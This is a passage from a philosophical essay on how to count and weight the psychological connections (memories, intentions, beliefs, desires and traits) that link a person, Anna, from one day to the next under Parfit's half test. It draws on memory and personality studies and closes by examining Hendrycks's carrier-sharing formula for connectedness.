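Storms compares his results with earlier diaries. Marigold Linton recorded at least two events a day for six years and found that she forgot them at a steady rate. Willem Wagenaar and Richard White each recorded one event a day and found, as Storms did, that the rate changed over time. None of these studies measured how much of an entire day people remember the next day, which we need to know to set the normal-day baseline. If forgetting is fastest at the start, how much Anna remembers may also depend on whether we ask her at breakfast on Tuesday or at midnight.

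### Measuring memory in bits

Measuring memory as information might avoid the problem of units. The psychologist Thomas Landauer tried this in 1986, using a method that Merkle describes. Landauer analysed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words and music, then took a test minutes or days later. Many of the tests offered a choice of answers, so even a vague memory could help. To allow for guessing, researchers often compared the scores with those of people who had never seen the material. Landauer then divided the information retained by the time spent learning.

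The result was close to two bits per second, whatever the material. (One bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.) Over a lifetime, that rate adds up to somewhat more than 10⁹ bits, though this estimate is probably accurate only to within a factor of ten. Landauer stated the limits of the estimate in the title of a follow-up paper, *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities* (1988).

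At two bits per second, 16 waking hours would leave Anna with 115,200 bits. How many memories that makes depends on how much information counts as one memory, which is the problem of grain again. If an average memory takes 100 bits, she has 1,152 memories of the day, and if it takes 10,000 bits, she has about 12. Landauer's rate also comes from people who were trying to learn something or at least attending to it, so it may not apply to the part of Monday that Anna spent staring out of a tram window.

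The comparison with people who never saw the material is more useful for Parfit's purposes than the number of bits. Suppose Anna says on Tuesday that she had soup. If she always has soup at that restaurant, a friend who knows her habits could have said the same without being there. Ruth's news about her mother is different, because Anna first heard it on Monday and could not have guessed it. Counting only what an informed friend could not guess is a practical way to check that a memory depends on the experience, as the causal condition requires. This method will leave out some real memories, since Anna may well remember the soup.

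### Remembering without a stored trace

The same check helps if Kourken Michaelian is right that a genuine memory need not draw on any information from the episode itself. On the narrow reading, the total would then be smaller than it first appeared, but there would still be one. Anna's memory of the soup would not count if it came entirely from other evenings. But her memory of Ruth's news must depend on something she heard, whether her brain stored it as one trace or as small changes spread across many.

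The wide reading depends much more on storage. It assumes that Anna has thousands of memories on Monday night while she is thinking about none of them, and that each one either lasts until morning or does not. If remembering is construction without stored episodes, there are no separate memories to count. Instead, her ability to give accurate accounts of her past lasts overnight, and that one ability can produce any number of accounts, depending on what people ask her. We could still ask her the same questions on both days and count those she answers correctly both times. But the total would depend largely on the choice of questions, so the wide reading needs an agreed set of questions more than it needs a theory of the brain.

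### Plans inside other plans

Intentions are hard to count, even though people can list what they mean to do, because one plan often contains others. Suppose that on Monday Anna decides to go to the coast in June, and intends to book a room for the trip by phoning the hotel. On Tuesday she phones and books the room. This could count as carrying out one intention, two, or part of a single larger one.

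In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), the philosopher Michael Bratman described plans as hierarchical, because an intention to reach an end contains intentions about the means. He also described them as partial, because people usually settle on the end first and fill in the means later.

The hierarchy alone would let the count grow without limit, since phoning the hotel involves finding the number, dialling it and asking about prices. But plans are partial, and only the steps that Anna had decided on by Monday night can connect Monday to Tuesday. If she had decided to phone the hotel, the call and the booking count as two connections, because either could have happened without the other. She might have phoned and found the hotel full, or booked online. If on Monday she had decided only to book a room somehow, only the booking counts, because she didn't form the intention to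 phone until Tuesday. Dialling the number adds nothing in either case, because she never decided to do it. This rule still allows borderline cases, since people cannot always say what they had decided and what they had taken for granted.

Anna's trip to the coast is still months away, so her intention to go is a persistence connection for as long as she keeps it. If she drops the intention, it supplies no connection, though her memory of having had it may count as a memory connection. In *The Diachronic Self, chapter 3*, Sarah plans to read Aristotle and then abandons the plan. She may remember the plan well, but it doesn't connect her to her earlier self.

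People often don't do things on the day they intended to. In *Why do we forget?*, Haas, Hering and colleagues (2026) asked 102 psychology students in Switzerland to list each evening two non-routine things they intended to do the next day. The following evening, the students reported whether they had done them. They had not done 565 of the 1,823 things they listed, or 31%. The researchers found almost the same proportion, 32%, in another team's data on 409 plans.

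The students' reasons matter for the count, because an intention that someone has not carried out may still exist. They blamed forgetting for fewer than 10% of the failures. Their most common explanation, given for about a third, was that they had rescheduled the task or changed their priorities. This category includes both people who still intend to write a letter but have moved it to Wednesday and people who no longer intend to write it because they now think it pointless. Forgetting does not always end an intention either. Anna might forget the letter all day, then feel at once that she must write it when Ruth phones. So at least 69% of the students' intentions connected one day to the next, and the true figure could be much higher.

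Intentions are harder to count. Haas and colleagues asked participants for two a night and got roughly that number, so their study measures how often people fulfil their intentions, not how many they form in a day. It also excluded routine tasks such as taking medicine or collecting children from school, which probably owe more to habit than to a decision made the night before. In *Prospective memories in the wild*, participants recorded their thoughts during daily life. Of their thoughts about the future, 59% concerned the next 24 hours, and as many as 45% involved forming an intention or updating an old one. These are proportions of thoughts, so they do not give a daily total either, but they suggest that two a night is far too few. They also show that intentions often change before people act on them. If Anna decides at lunch to send Ruth a card instead of a letter, it seems reasonable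 to count the connection, since her aim of writing to Ruth has lasted.

### A tally for one ordinary day

We can use these rules to make a rough count for an ordinary Monday and Tuesday in Anna's life. Some of the figures come from the studies, and others are guesses.

The low figure for Monday's memories uses the eight events a day from Sastre Gomez and colleagues and assumes that Anna remembers them all. The high figure extends the same rate to 16 waking hours, which gives 11 events, and allows eight details for each, the same number as for the dinner with Ruth. For intentions, the low figure assumes that she has two plans, carries out one and drops the other. The high figure assumes ten plans with three settled steps each. At the students' rate, she carries out 21 of the 30 steps, and we assume that she keeps the other nine for later.

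For older memories, the low figure is the 1,625 events that Storms remembered. This is surely too low, since it covers only events he wrote down and none from before he was 37. The high figure counts four details for each memory, because old memories have usually lost some details.

| Connection between Monday and Tuesday | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Monday's events that Anna remembers | 8 | 88 |
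| Monday's intentions that she carries out | 1 | 21 |
| Monday's intentions that she keeps for later | 0 | 9 |
| **Total on the narrow reading** | **9** | **118** |
| Older memories that she keeps | 1,625 | 6,500 |
| **Total on the wide reading** | **1,634** | **6,618** |

The highest total is more than 700 times the lowest, for the same person and the same two days. Most of the difference comes from the older memories. Without those, the remaining memories and intentions fall far short of the "several thousand" connections that Parfit mentions as a possibility between one day and the next, so beliefs, desires and traits would have to supply nearly all of the rest.

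Counting the older memories also makes intentions a very small share of the total. On the narrow reading, intentions make up one in nine connections at the low end and about a quarter at the high end. On the wide reading, they make up less than half of one percent at both ends. If Anna woke on Tuesday with none of her earlier plans, the wide total would fall by at most 30, no more than if she had forgotten 30 details of old holidays.

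## Counting beliefs, desires and character traits

Anna's memories of Monday and the plans she made that day account for at most 118 connections between her on Monday and her on Tuesday. On both days she also believes that Ruth has a brother and that there are eight planets, wants to live by the sea, and is patient with friends and short with officials. Each of these is a persistence connection, and she must have a great many more.

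Beliefs, desires and character traits are harder to count than events. Someone counting Monday's experiences can at least go through the day in order. Anna's belief about the planets can't be counted this way, because she may not have thought about it for years. It is also unclear where that belief ends and her other beliefs about the planets begin.

### Beliefs without end

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), Anna believes that there are eight planets. It seems natural to say that she also believes that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on for every larger number. She would agree to any of these claims if asked, and she would be surprised to learn that one was false. So she appears to have infinitely many beliefs about the number of planets.

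The problem doesn't depend on numbers. In *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief* (2025), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel describes a woman, Cynthia, who knows there are a few bottles of beer in her fridge. She also believes there are at least three cheap beers in the kitchen, and about four bottled beers in the usual place. If such beliefs can vary in nine respects, such as location, price and brand, with ten options for each, there are a billion combinations. Schwitzgebel concludes that Cynthia plausibly has that many beliefs about her beer.

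An infinite total would make Parfit's inequality useless. Nearly everyone keeps some belief like Anna's overnight, so *N* would be infinite. Whenever *n* is infinite too, *n* ≥ *N*/2 holds, because we can pair the members of half an endless list with the members of the whole list and have none left over. An illness could destroy everything in Anna's mind except her belief that there are eight planets, and she would still count as strongly connected to herself the day before.

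Counting only beliefs that do not follow from others could reduce the total to one. This rule excludes Anna's belief that there are fewer than nine planets, because it follows from her belief that there are eight. But if she also believes that Ruth has a brother, she presumably believes both things together, and each of the shorter beliefs follows from this longer one. Repeating this step combines everything she believes into a single belief, which is the only one the rule counts. Totals from one to infinity are therefore logically possible, and we need some fact about Anna's mind to choose between them.

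### Counting only what the mind has stored

Jerry Fodor thought that the mind stores beliefs as something like sentences in an internal language. On this view, Anna believes that there are eight planets if her mind contains a representation with that content that she can use in reasoning and deciding what to do. Philosophers with such views usually call stored beliefs explicit and other beliefs implicit, or tacit. Daniel Dennett suggested that people believe something implicitly if they could quickly derive it from their explicit beliefs. Anna then needs to store only one sentence about the number of planets, and can work out the rest when someone asks.

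A rule that counts only explicit beliefs gives a finite total, because a brain has room for only finitely many sentences, but that total is hard to find. Cynthia may have stored "there's beer in the fridge" and left "there's Lucky Lager in the fridge" tacit, or the other way round. She may have stored both, or neither if both follow from something else. Schwitzgebel argues that no evidence from cognitive science supports a sharp division between explicit and tacit beliefs, and that it is hard to see how anyone could test for one. Researchers might time her answers to questions about beer and about Lucky Lager, but the wording of a question also affects how long people take to answer.

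Even with perfect knowledge of what Cynthia's brain had stored, the rule would give odd results. Suppose that on Monday her brain stores the sentence "there are four bottles in the door, all Lucky Lager". Overnight it replaces this with two sentences, one about the number of bottles and one about the brand. She would answer every question as before and go to the fridge just as readily. But Monday's sentence would be gone, so a strict count would record a lost belief, even though nothing about Cynthia had changed that could matter to whether she is the same person.

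The rule also leaves out some convictions that people never store. Dennett and Fodor both discussed a chess program that nearly always tries to get its queen out early, although its programmers wrote neither that instruction nor anything that quickly implies it. The tendency results from many other features of the program. Similarly, Anna may act in many small ways as if strangers were honest, without having stored that thought. This conviction seems a better candidate for a connection with her earlier self than a stored sentence about the fridge.

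Adding implicit beliefs to the count makes the total infinite again and includes things that Anna does not believe at all. She knows that a number is divisible by 3 only if the sum of its digits is, so she could quickly work out that 112 is not divisible by 3. Until she does, she hardly seems to believe it. The philosophers Hartry Field and William Lycan noted that how quickly someone can work something out is a matter of degree, so there is no sharp line between what a person implicitly believes and what they could merely work out.

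Robert Audi distinguished believing something from being disposed to believe it. Before Anna adds up the digits, she is only disposed to believe that 112 is not divisible by 3. We could turn this distinction into a strict rule that counts a belief only if the person has formed it, by noticing something, hearing it from someone or working it out. The total would then be finite, since nobody has had time to form infinitely many beliefs. But the rule would exclude some of what most people would call beliefs, such as Cynthia's belief that she has fewer than a thousand beers, if the thought has never occurred to her.

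An interviewer would also struggle to apply the strict rule. If he asks Anna whether Ruth is shorter than a bus, she will say yes, but she probably can't tell him whether she had formed that belief before he asked. She has formed it now, so the interview adds to the total it was supposed to measure.

### Beliefs as maps and as patterns of behaviour

Other philosophers doubt that beliefs come as separate sentences. Frank Ramsey called belief a map by which we steer, and David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson developed the comparison. A map of the solar system that shows eight planets also shows that there are fewer than nine, without a separate note saying so. If a cartographer moves a mountain further north, its distance from everything else on the map changes at once. In *Thinking with maps*, Elisabeth Camp (2007) complains that philosophers of mind concentrate on language and give little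 attention to maps, charts and diagrams.

If beliefs are like a map, there may be no right number of them. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson, in a passage quoted in Blumson's *Mental Maps*, say that we could make many jigsaw puzzles out of one map, but that none would have a claim to contain "all and only the most basic units". On this view, the number of beliefs Anna has would depend on how we chose to divide up what she believes.

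Blumson replies that one way of dividing a map can be better than another, and takes his argument from Gareth Evans's work on language. A language with ten names and ten predicates can form 100 sentences. Its speakers might have learned each sentence separately, which would give them 100 abilities, or learned the words, which would give them 20. We can tell which by seeing which sentences they stop understanding together. If a speaker who forgets one name stops understanding the ten sentences that contain it, she had learned the words. Blumson thinks map readers' abilities show in the same way which parts of a map matter for understanding it.

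I don't think this gives us a number of beliefs, because a speaker with 20 abilities understands 100 sentences and may believe any number of them. But Evans's test does suggest a practical unit, which is whatever people normally learn and lose together. If Anna would lose all her beliefs about Ruth's new job at once when she forgot about the job, they could count as one. This unit depends on which beliefs actually go together, not on which could be separated, so it does not lead to ever smaller parts. Applying it would require a great deal of evidence about how people forget.

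The comparison with maps also suggests a way to measure beliefs without counting them. Someone comparing two editions of a map might find that 90% of the area is unchanged without first dividing it into basic units. A share like this would be enough for Parfit's inequality, which depends only on the ratio of *n* to *N*. But the method works for maps because everyone agrees on how to measure area. To apply it to Anna, we would first have to decide how much space her knowledge of Ruth takes up compared with her knowledge of the planets.

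Schwitzgebel (2000) argues in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* that to believe something is to be disposed to act, feel and think in the ways we associate with that belief. Someone who believes there is beer in the fridge will tend to say so, look there when she wants one, and feel surprised if there is none. No single disposition is necessary. A stingy man may tell a thirsty visitor that he has no beer while still believing that he has some, and his wish to keep it explains the denial. On this account, people can also be in between believing something and not believing it, for example when they are gradually forgetting it.

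A persistence connection could then hold in part. Suppose Anna knows on Monday that Ruth's office has moved. On Tuesday she gives the new address when asked, but sets off for the old one. Scoring the belief as 1 or 0 would misdescribe her. A fraction would be better, but there is no exact fraction, because the list of relevant dispositions is endless and some are more central than others. Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, reject Schwitzgebel's theory, but a counting rule could still give partial credit in cases like Anna's without adopting it.

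Robert Stalnaker's theory also allows for half-belief. He identifies what someone believes with the set of possible situations in which the belief would be true. A child learning that her father is a doctor can half believe it, because she has ruled out only some of the situations in which he is not one. But every mathematical truth is true in all possible situations, so on the simplest version of the theory, all of Anna's true mathematical beliefs count as one. Stalnaker tries to avoid this by treating mathematical beliefs as beliefs about sentences, but few philosophers have accepted this approach.

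Dennett's own view of belief makes the total even less definite. He thinks Anna has a belief if attributing it to her helps capture a pattern in her behaviour. Two incompatible sets of attributions may capture the pattern equally well, and then there may be no fact about whether she has a particular belief. If so, more research couldn't settle whether to count it.

The most workable method is to ask a fixed list of questions, as with Anna's older memories. It works whether her answers come from stored sentences, a map or a set of dispositions. But the total depends on the questions chosen, and someone could fill the list with questions about planets, so anyone reporting the total would also need to publish the list.

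### One desire or many

Desires raise the same problem as beliefs, which is that a person seems to have endlessly many. If Anna wants to live by the sea, she presumably also wants not to live in a desert or down a mine. Desires also raise a second problem, because people want some things for the sake of other things. Anna wants Ruth to be happy, so she wants to write something cheerful, find a stamp and catch the evening post. Parfit calls an aim instrumental if it is a mere means to something else, as being rich is for everyone but misers, and ultimate if it is not.

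Anna has one desire on Monday night if we count only her ultimate desire, and four if we also count the instrumental ones. By Tuesday night she has posted the letter and no longer has the three instrumental desires. She has therefore kept all of her desires on the first count and a quarter of them on the second.

If we use the long list, a successful day can count as a loss of psychological connections. Anna no longer wants a stamp because she found one, and we already count that success in the connection between her intention and the letter. It seems better to leave out desires that end only because they are satisfied. Instrumental desires can also end because a belief has changed. If Anna learned that Ruth hates getting letters, she would stop wanting to write one, but she would want Ruth to be happy as much as before.

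Other desires come and go. Anna wants coffee on Monday morning and again on Tuesday morning, but not at midnight. We could count this as two short desires with the same object, or as one lasting desire that she notices only at breakfast. The lasting desire connects the two days more clearly because it explains why she wants coffee on both mornings. Counting it once also avoids adding a new connection each morning.

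A rule that counts only ultimate and lasting desires would probably give a fairly short list. It would still be hard to draw up, because people often don't know why they want things. Anna may think she wants to live by the sea for its own sake, and then find that any quiet town would satisfy her.

### How many traits a person has

The number of traits depends on who made the list. In *Trait-Names* (1936), the psychologists Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert collected 17,953 words for describing people from an English dictionary and classed 4,504 of them as names of stable traits. Many psychologists now use five broad dimensions: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. A questionnaire that Paul Costa and Robert McCrae published in 1992 divides each of these into six narrower facets, thirty in all.

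Suppose Anna has always been tidy and then stops. If 500 of the dictionary words described her before and perhaps five of them, such as "neat" and "orderly", no longer do, she has lost 1% of her traits. On the list of facets, one of thirty has changed, or about 3%. On the list of five dimensions, she has become somewhat less conscientious but has lost no trait.

The lists also differ in whether they include bodily dispositions, such as being deft or awkward and quick or sluggish, which affect how a person does almost everything. *The Diachronic Self, chapter 3* follows Amélie Rorty and David Wong in including them, but the five dimensions mostly leave them out.

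Everyone has some level of extraversion, so a person cannot lose it in the way that they can forget a dinner. We have to ask how much the level has changed. If we calculate the percentage of a trait that has persisted by dividing the later score by the earlier one, the result depends on where the designers of the questionnaire put the zero. Suppose that Anna's score for patience falls from 4 to 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, so that 75% of the trait has persisted by this measure. If the scale had run from 0 to 4, the same answers would have given scores of 3 and 2, and the result would have been 67%.

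A better rule is to count a trait as having persisted if it has changed no more than people's traits normally change from one day to the next. The count is then a whole number and does not depend on where the scale's zero is set. Someone could still change completely over twenty years through small steps, each within the limit. The trait would then count as persisting from each day to the next but not over the whole period, as it should under Parfit's distinction between continuity and connectedness.

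Psychologists have measured the stability of traits over much longer periods than a day. In *The rank-order consistency of personality traits from childhood to old age*, Roberts and DelVecchio (2000) collected 3,217 correlations from 152 studies that had tested the same people more than once. For an interval of 6.7 years, the average correlation between the two tests was 0.31 in childhood, 0.54 during the college years and 0.64 at age 30. It levelled off at about 0.74 between the ages of 50 and 70. In *The Development of the Rank-Order Stability of the Big Five*, Seifert, Rohrer and colleagues (2022) note that studies have produced conflicting results on whether stability falls in old age.

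A correlation of 0.74 measures how well people keep their places relative to one another, so it does not mean that a woman of 60 has kept 74% of the traits she had at 53. Suppose that three people score 20, 30 and 40 for anxiety, and seven years later they score 30, 40 and 50. The correlation is 1, although all three have become much more anxious. If their scores had instead gone from 30, 31 and 32 to 32, 31 and 30, the correlation would have been −1, although nobody had moved by more than two points. Counting one person's connections requires that person's own scores, which the correlation does not provide.

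The meta-analysis *Personality Stability and Change* (2022) found that measures of narrow personality facets were less stable than measures of broad dimensions. Someone who counts thirty facets will therefore tend to find more change than someone who counts five dimensions, even in the same people.

### Opinions from one survey to the next

The closest thing to a repeated count of beliefs is a panel survey, in which researchers ask the same people the same questions years apart. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse analysed interviews with Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical policy question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had tossed a coin each time.

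Converse concluded that this apparent rapid loss of beliefs arose because many people had no real opinion on these questions and answered more or less at random. Answers from 1956 predicted those of 1960 about as well as answers from 1958 did. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the 1958 answers should have predicted them better. As a rough illustration, if 30% of people kept a firm opinion and the other 70% tossed a coin each time, 65% (13 in 20) would take the same side twice.

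Christopher Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, attributed most of the changes in people's answers to vague questions, which people with settled opinions could answer differently on different occasions. On either explanation, a changed answer often doesn't mean that a belief was lost. In Audi's terms, many of Converse's respondents may have been disposed to form an opinion when an interviewer asked for one, without holding it before or after.

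Even if every changed answer were a lost belief, a loss of 35% over two years, at a steady rate, would be only about 0.06% a day, or six beliefs in 10,000. These were also opinions about government policy, which many people rarely think about, and Anna is much less likely to change her mind about whether Ruth has a brother.

Some beliefs vanish within hours, such as Anna's belief that the tram is late. *The Diachronic Self* describes a vast number of everyday beliefs as transitory in this way. They make little difference to the count, which includes only beliefs that last from one day to the next. Other people also lose such beliefs on a normal day, so the count for a normal day excludes them too.

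### How beliefs hide the loss of a day

Almost all of Anna's older beliefs survive the night, so counting them can hide the loss of a day, just as counting her older memories can. Suppose that, besides the 118 connections through recent memories and intentions, she has 1,000 beliefs, desires and traits that last from Monday to Tuesday. If her day is typical, *N* is 1,118. If she instead wakes on Tuesday with no memory of Monday and none of Monday's plans, she still has 1,000 connections, or 89% of the normal number. With 100,000 lasting beliefs, desires and traits, she would have 99.9%.

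118 lasting beliefs, desires and traits would be enough to keep her at half of *N*, and Anna surely has more than that, even on a very coarse counting rule. She would lose a few beliefs along with her memories, such as her belief that Ruth is unhappy, but far too few to affect the verdict. So if every connection counts equally, forgetting an entire day could never break the chain and would barely change the total.

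Counting connections this way also implies that complete amnesia is easy to survive, as Parfit thinks it should be. He points out that most people with amnesia forget their experiences and facts about their own lives, but remember other facts and how to speak or swim. If Cynthia really has a billion beliefs about the beer in her fridge, keeping those beliefs would give her more than enough connections to survive.

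Changes of character have just as little effect on an unweighted total. Parfit writes that he would rather suffer amnesia than have surgery that gave him "a quite different and obnoxious character". Suppose that surgeons reversed all thirty facets of Anna's personality and left her other mental states alone. If those facets are among her 1,000 lasting states, she would lose 30 of 1,118 connections, fewer than she would lose by forgetting Monday, and keep 97% of the normal total.

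## Deciding whether some connections weigh more

Most people would think that reversing Anna's personality changes her far more than counting every connection equally suggests, so perhaps her traits should weigh more than her memory of the soup.

Equal weights are simple, and they spare us from deciding what matters about a person. A nun and a stamp collector might disagree about whether it is worse to lose a faith or a hobby, but they could still agree on a count. Unequal weights also make it easier to cheat. A man who wanted to believe that his mother was still the same person despite her dementia could give most of the weight to whatever she had kept.

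But weighting all connections equally is also a judgment about what matters. It implies that Anna's memory of the soup connects her to herself on Monday as much as her love for Ruth does, which few people would accept. It doesn't prevent cheating either, because dividing a memory into eight parts has the same effect as giving it eight times the weight.

Weights are easy to add to the half test. We add up the weights of the connections that hold instead of counting them, and do the same for the normal day. Only the ratios between weights matter, since doubling every weight would double both *n* and *N*. It is harder to find a good reason for any particular set of weights.

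### Features that differ from person to person

Parfit's own reason for unequal weights is that some connections are distinctive. He points out in endnote 6 that all English speakers share a vast number of memories of how to speak English. Suppose Anna knows 20,000 English words, and each counts as one connection. Adding these to the 1,118 connections she already had makes *N* 21,118. If an illness destroyed everything except her vocabulary, she would still have about 95% of the normal number.

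Parfit goes further in endnote 26, part of his discussion of an objection by the philosopher Bernard Williams. In the imagined case, a surgeon operates on Parfit's brain while he is conscious and in pain. The surgeon erases his memories, then gives him apparent memories of Napoleon's life and finally Napoleon's character. It is hard to believe that the pain would at some point stop being Parfit's. Yet no psychological continuity seems to remain, so the Psychological Criterion looks false. Strictly speaking, some continuity does remain, because the person in pain still knows how to walk and run. Parfit replies that the criterion "should not appeal to" this kind of continuity.

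So walking and running get no weight, whereas endnote 6 requires only that distinctive connections get more weight than common ones. The two notes are compatible if a feature's weight falls to zero when practically everyone has it. Neither note is a reason to leave out all abilities, since some, such as playing a particular sonata by heart, vary greatly from person to person.

Parfit illustrates distinctiveness with imaginary people who reproduce by dividing, as amoebae do. The first, Eve, divides into Secunda and Tertia, who both start life with her character and quasi-memories of her experiences. They divide in turn, and so on. Over the generations, the quasi-memories fade, people achieve their ambitions and form new ones, and characters change. The fiftieth person down the line, Quinquagesima, is psychologically continuous with Eve through an unbroken chain. She has also inherited some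 of Eve's general knowledge, such as the fact that people reproduce by dividing, and abilities such as speaking and swimming. But she has none of the features that distinguished Eve from everybody else, so the two are not distinctively connected.

Suppose that Eve had 1,000 features, that everyone in the community shared 600 of them, and that *N* is 1,000. On an unweighted count, Quinquagesima is strongly connected to Eve. If common features weigh nothing, she has no connections to Eve. The second answer seems better, because everyone else in Quinquagesima's generation inherited the same 600 features. On the unweighted count, they would all be strongly connected to Eve, however different their characters and memories had become.

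Among ordinary people, the causal condition already prevents Anna's English from connecting her to strangers who speak it, since they did not get their English from her. But her mother taught her to speak, and the Widest version of the criterion accepts any cause, so on that version the words Anna learned from her mother might connect the two of them. Giving such common knowledge little weight would make this connection harmless.

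However, giving distinctive connections more weight fits badly with Parfit's view that people could survive complete amnesia. Heiphetz, Strohminger and Young (2017) note that autobiographical memory is unique to each individual, so memories of experiences are among a person's most distinctive connections. At the high end of the earlier tally, Anna had 88 connections through memories of Monday, 30 through intentions and 6,500 through older memories. Suppose that 100 of her 1,000 lasting beliefs, desires and traits are also distinctive, and that only distinctive connections count. *N* is then 6,718, and if amnesia destroyed only her memories of experiences, she would keep 130 connections, or 2%. On the narrow reading, which leaves out the older memories, *N* is 218 and she would keep 60%. Parfit can therefore hold both views only if he counts memories narrowly or has some other reason to give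 them less weight.

Weighting connections by distinctiveness also undervalues important features that most people share. Nearly everyone has a conscience, so if Anna lost hers overnight, a count of distinctive connections might hardly change. But Ruth would probably say that Anna had become a different person.

### Ranking the kinds of connection

Max More's ranking avoids this problem because it does not depend on what other people are like. In chapter 3 of *The Diachronic Self*, he ranks memory lowest. He imagines having all of Winston Churchill's memories of the Second World War while being timid, indecisive and uninterested in politics. He thinks a small part of Churchill would have survived in him, but too little to comfort Churchill's family.

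In More's ranking of psychological connections, ordinary beliefs come just above memory, because even lasting ones, such as a belief about which comedian is the cleverest, often affect little else in a person's life. Religious and political convictions rank much higher. Dispositions such as generosity or suspicion also matter a good deal. Abilities matter greatly over short periods but less over long ones, because people neglect old skills and learn new ones.

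Values and projects rank highest. More adapts his account of values from the philosopher Stephen White. A desire is one of Anna's values if it is a firm commitment, or if many of her other desires support it and she would keep it after reflecting on them all. Her wish to be a loyal friend probably qualifies, unlike her wish for coffee. A project is a long-term plan that organises values, desires and beliefs, and it can explain actions that would make little sense on their own.

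In part of his argument, More seems to count durability twice. He gives dispositions more weight over long periods because they last longer than most beliefs. But a count of connections over twenty years already favors dispositions for lasting, since it includes a disposition that lasts all twenty years and leaves out a belief that lasts for a morning. His better argument is that values and projects influence much more of what a person thinks and does.

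More declines to turn the ranking into numbers, which he says would be "quantitative pseudo-precision". This is reasonable, but a ranking alone often can't settle the half test. Suppose Anna keeps all her values and projects and 40% of everything else. She passes if values and projects make up at least a sixth of the normal total, and otherwise fails. The ranking is enough for simpler comparisons. For example, it implies that losing ten values is worse than losing ten ordinary beliefs.

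The case of children limits how much weight projects can have. More says that most children and many adolescents have almost no lasting projects. If projects supplied more than half of the total on a normal adult day, a healthy child without any would fail the test every day. So either projects must supply less than half, or children need a separate baseline.

### Dividing the credit among carriers

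In *Eigenism*, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2026) gives an exact formula for how much reason an agent, human or artificial, has to care about the wellbeing of each being, including itself. He argues that its concern should be proportional to how much of the agent's pattern that being carries. A pattern is the collection of memories, relationships, values and other traits that make the agent who it is.

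Hendrycks pictures the pattern as a mosaic of tiles, each of which is a piece of information. In the simplest case the tiles are independent, so that knowing one is no help in guessing another. Connectedness is then

*c*ᵤ(*i*) = (1 / *H*(*u*)) × Σ *H*(*X*) / *k*(*X*)

*u* is the agent's pattern, and *i* is the being whose connectedness we want to know, which can be the agent itself. *X* is a tile, and the sum (Σ) runs over every tile that *u* and *i* share. *H*(*X*) is the information in the tile, which we can measure in bits. *k*(*X*) is the number of beings that currently carry the tile. (Hendrycks writes this as *n*(*X*), but *n* already stands for a number of connections here.) *H*(*u*) is the total information in the pattern, and dividing by it keeps the result between 0 and 1.

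The division by *k*(*X*) comes from the Shapley value, a rule in game theory for sharing credit among people who produce something together. If the carriers of one tile arrive in random order, the first contributes the whole tile and the others add nothing new. With *k* carriers, each has a one in *k* chance of arriving first, so on average each contributes *H*(*X*)/*k*. Where tiles are not independent, Hendrycks uses a more general version of the same rule, which usually takes too much computation to apply to a whole population.

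Suppose Anna's pattern on Monday has four tiles, totaling 100 bits. Only Anna remembers a summer she spent on a farm. Ruth also remembers their dinner, Anna's two brothers also know a family story, and about a billion other people also know English. The last column gives Anna's share if a machine makes two exact copies of her overnight.

| Tile | Bits | Carriers | Anna's share | Her share after two copies |
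|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer on the farm | 42 | 1 | 42 | 14 |
| Dinner with Ruth | 20 | 2 | 10 | 5 |
| Family story | 15 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| English | 23 | about a billion | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| **Total** | **100** | | **57** | **22** |

Before the copying, Anna's connectedness to her own pattern is 0.57. Ruth's connectedness to Anna's pattern is 0.10, each brother's is 0.05, and the world's other English speakers share the remaining 0.23. The figures add up to 1, as Hendrycks intends. The formula gives little weight to common knowledge, much as Parfit wanted.

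After the copying, Anna's figure falls to 0.22, although nothing in her mind has changed. Hendrycks does not use Parfit's half test, but if we applied it here, taking 0.57 as the normal figure from one day to the next, the threshold would be 0.285 and Anna would no longer be strongly connected to herself on Monday. Other people's deaths raise the figure. If there had been no copies and Ruth had died in the night, Anna would have become the only person who remembered the dinner, and her connectedness would have risen to 0.67.

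Hendrycks thinks copies should share the credit. If only a thousand copies of *Hamlet* existed, he says, shredding 999 would leave the play intact. Similarly, an AI system that made a thousand identical copies of itself for a coding task and then shut down 999 would lose very little. He uses the same idea to argue that a vast number of barely happy newcomers would not improve a flourishing community. If they share only generic features with it, they divide the credit for those features among more people and add nothing new.

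He may be right that little is lost when 999 copies go. But each of the thousand books contains the whole of *Hamlet*. Dividing by the number of carriers measures how much the pattern depends on one carrier, not how much of the pattern that carrier has. Hendrycks comes close to this distinction in an optional refinement, where he adds a separate number for how irreplaceable a carrier is, because connectedness alone does not show how bad it would be to lose one. That number could account for copies, so connectedness would not have to.

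Parfit cannot accept dividing by the number of carriers, because he thinks Secunda and Tertia are both *fully* connected to Eve when she divides, and Hendrycks's formula would give each of them at most half. The case also shows that "distinctive" cannot mean "carried by nobody else". Secunda and Tertia share everything with each other at first, so on that definition they would have no distinctive connections to Eve. Parfit must mean features that usually differ between people, or that differed before the division.

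A milder form of the problem affects any rule based on rarity. Suppose Anna is one of very few people with a passion for bell-ringing when she is twenty, but it has become a craze by the time she is forty. Her passion has not changed, but under such a rule it now connects her less to her younger self. We could avoid this by comparing her only with people alive when she was twenty. Later crazes and copies would then make no difference, but her surroundings still might. Her French would be distinctive if she had grown up in a Japanese village and ordinary if she had grown up in Lyon, and it is strange for her connection to her own past to depend on her neighbours.

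Another problem with measuring weight in bits is that information is not the same as importance. If Anna memorised a random thirty-digit number, it would carry about 100 bits, as much information as her entire pattern in the table. Hendrycks recognises that the standard measure gives random noise a high score, and he suggests measuring organised structure instead. This would solve the problem of the random number, but a detailed knowledge of railway timetables is highly organised and could still outweigh a simple, lasting wish to be kind.

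Hendrycks also gives rough estimates for a representative person. The person's own connectedness is 0.577, compared with 0.093 for a spouse, 0.085 for an only child and 0.020 for a best friend. He derives these from factors such as time spent together and shared conversations, and he calls the hours and rates of forgetting "informed guesses". The person still has all of their pattern, but their own figure is below 1 because other people get credit for the parts they share.

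### What people judge to matter

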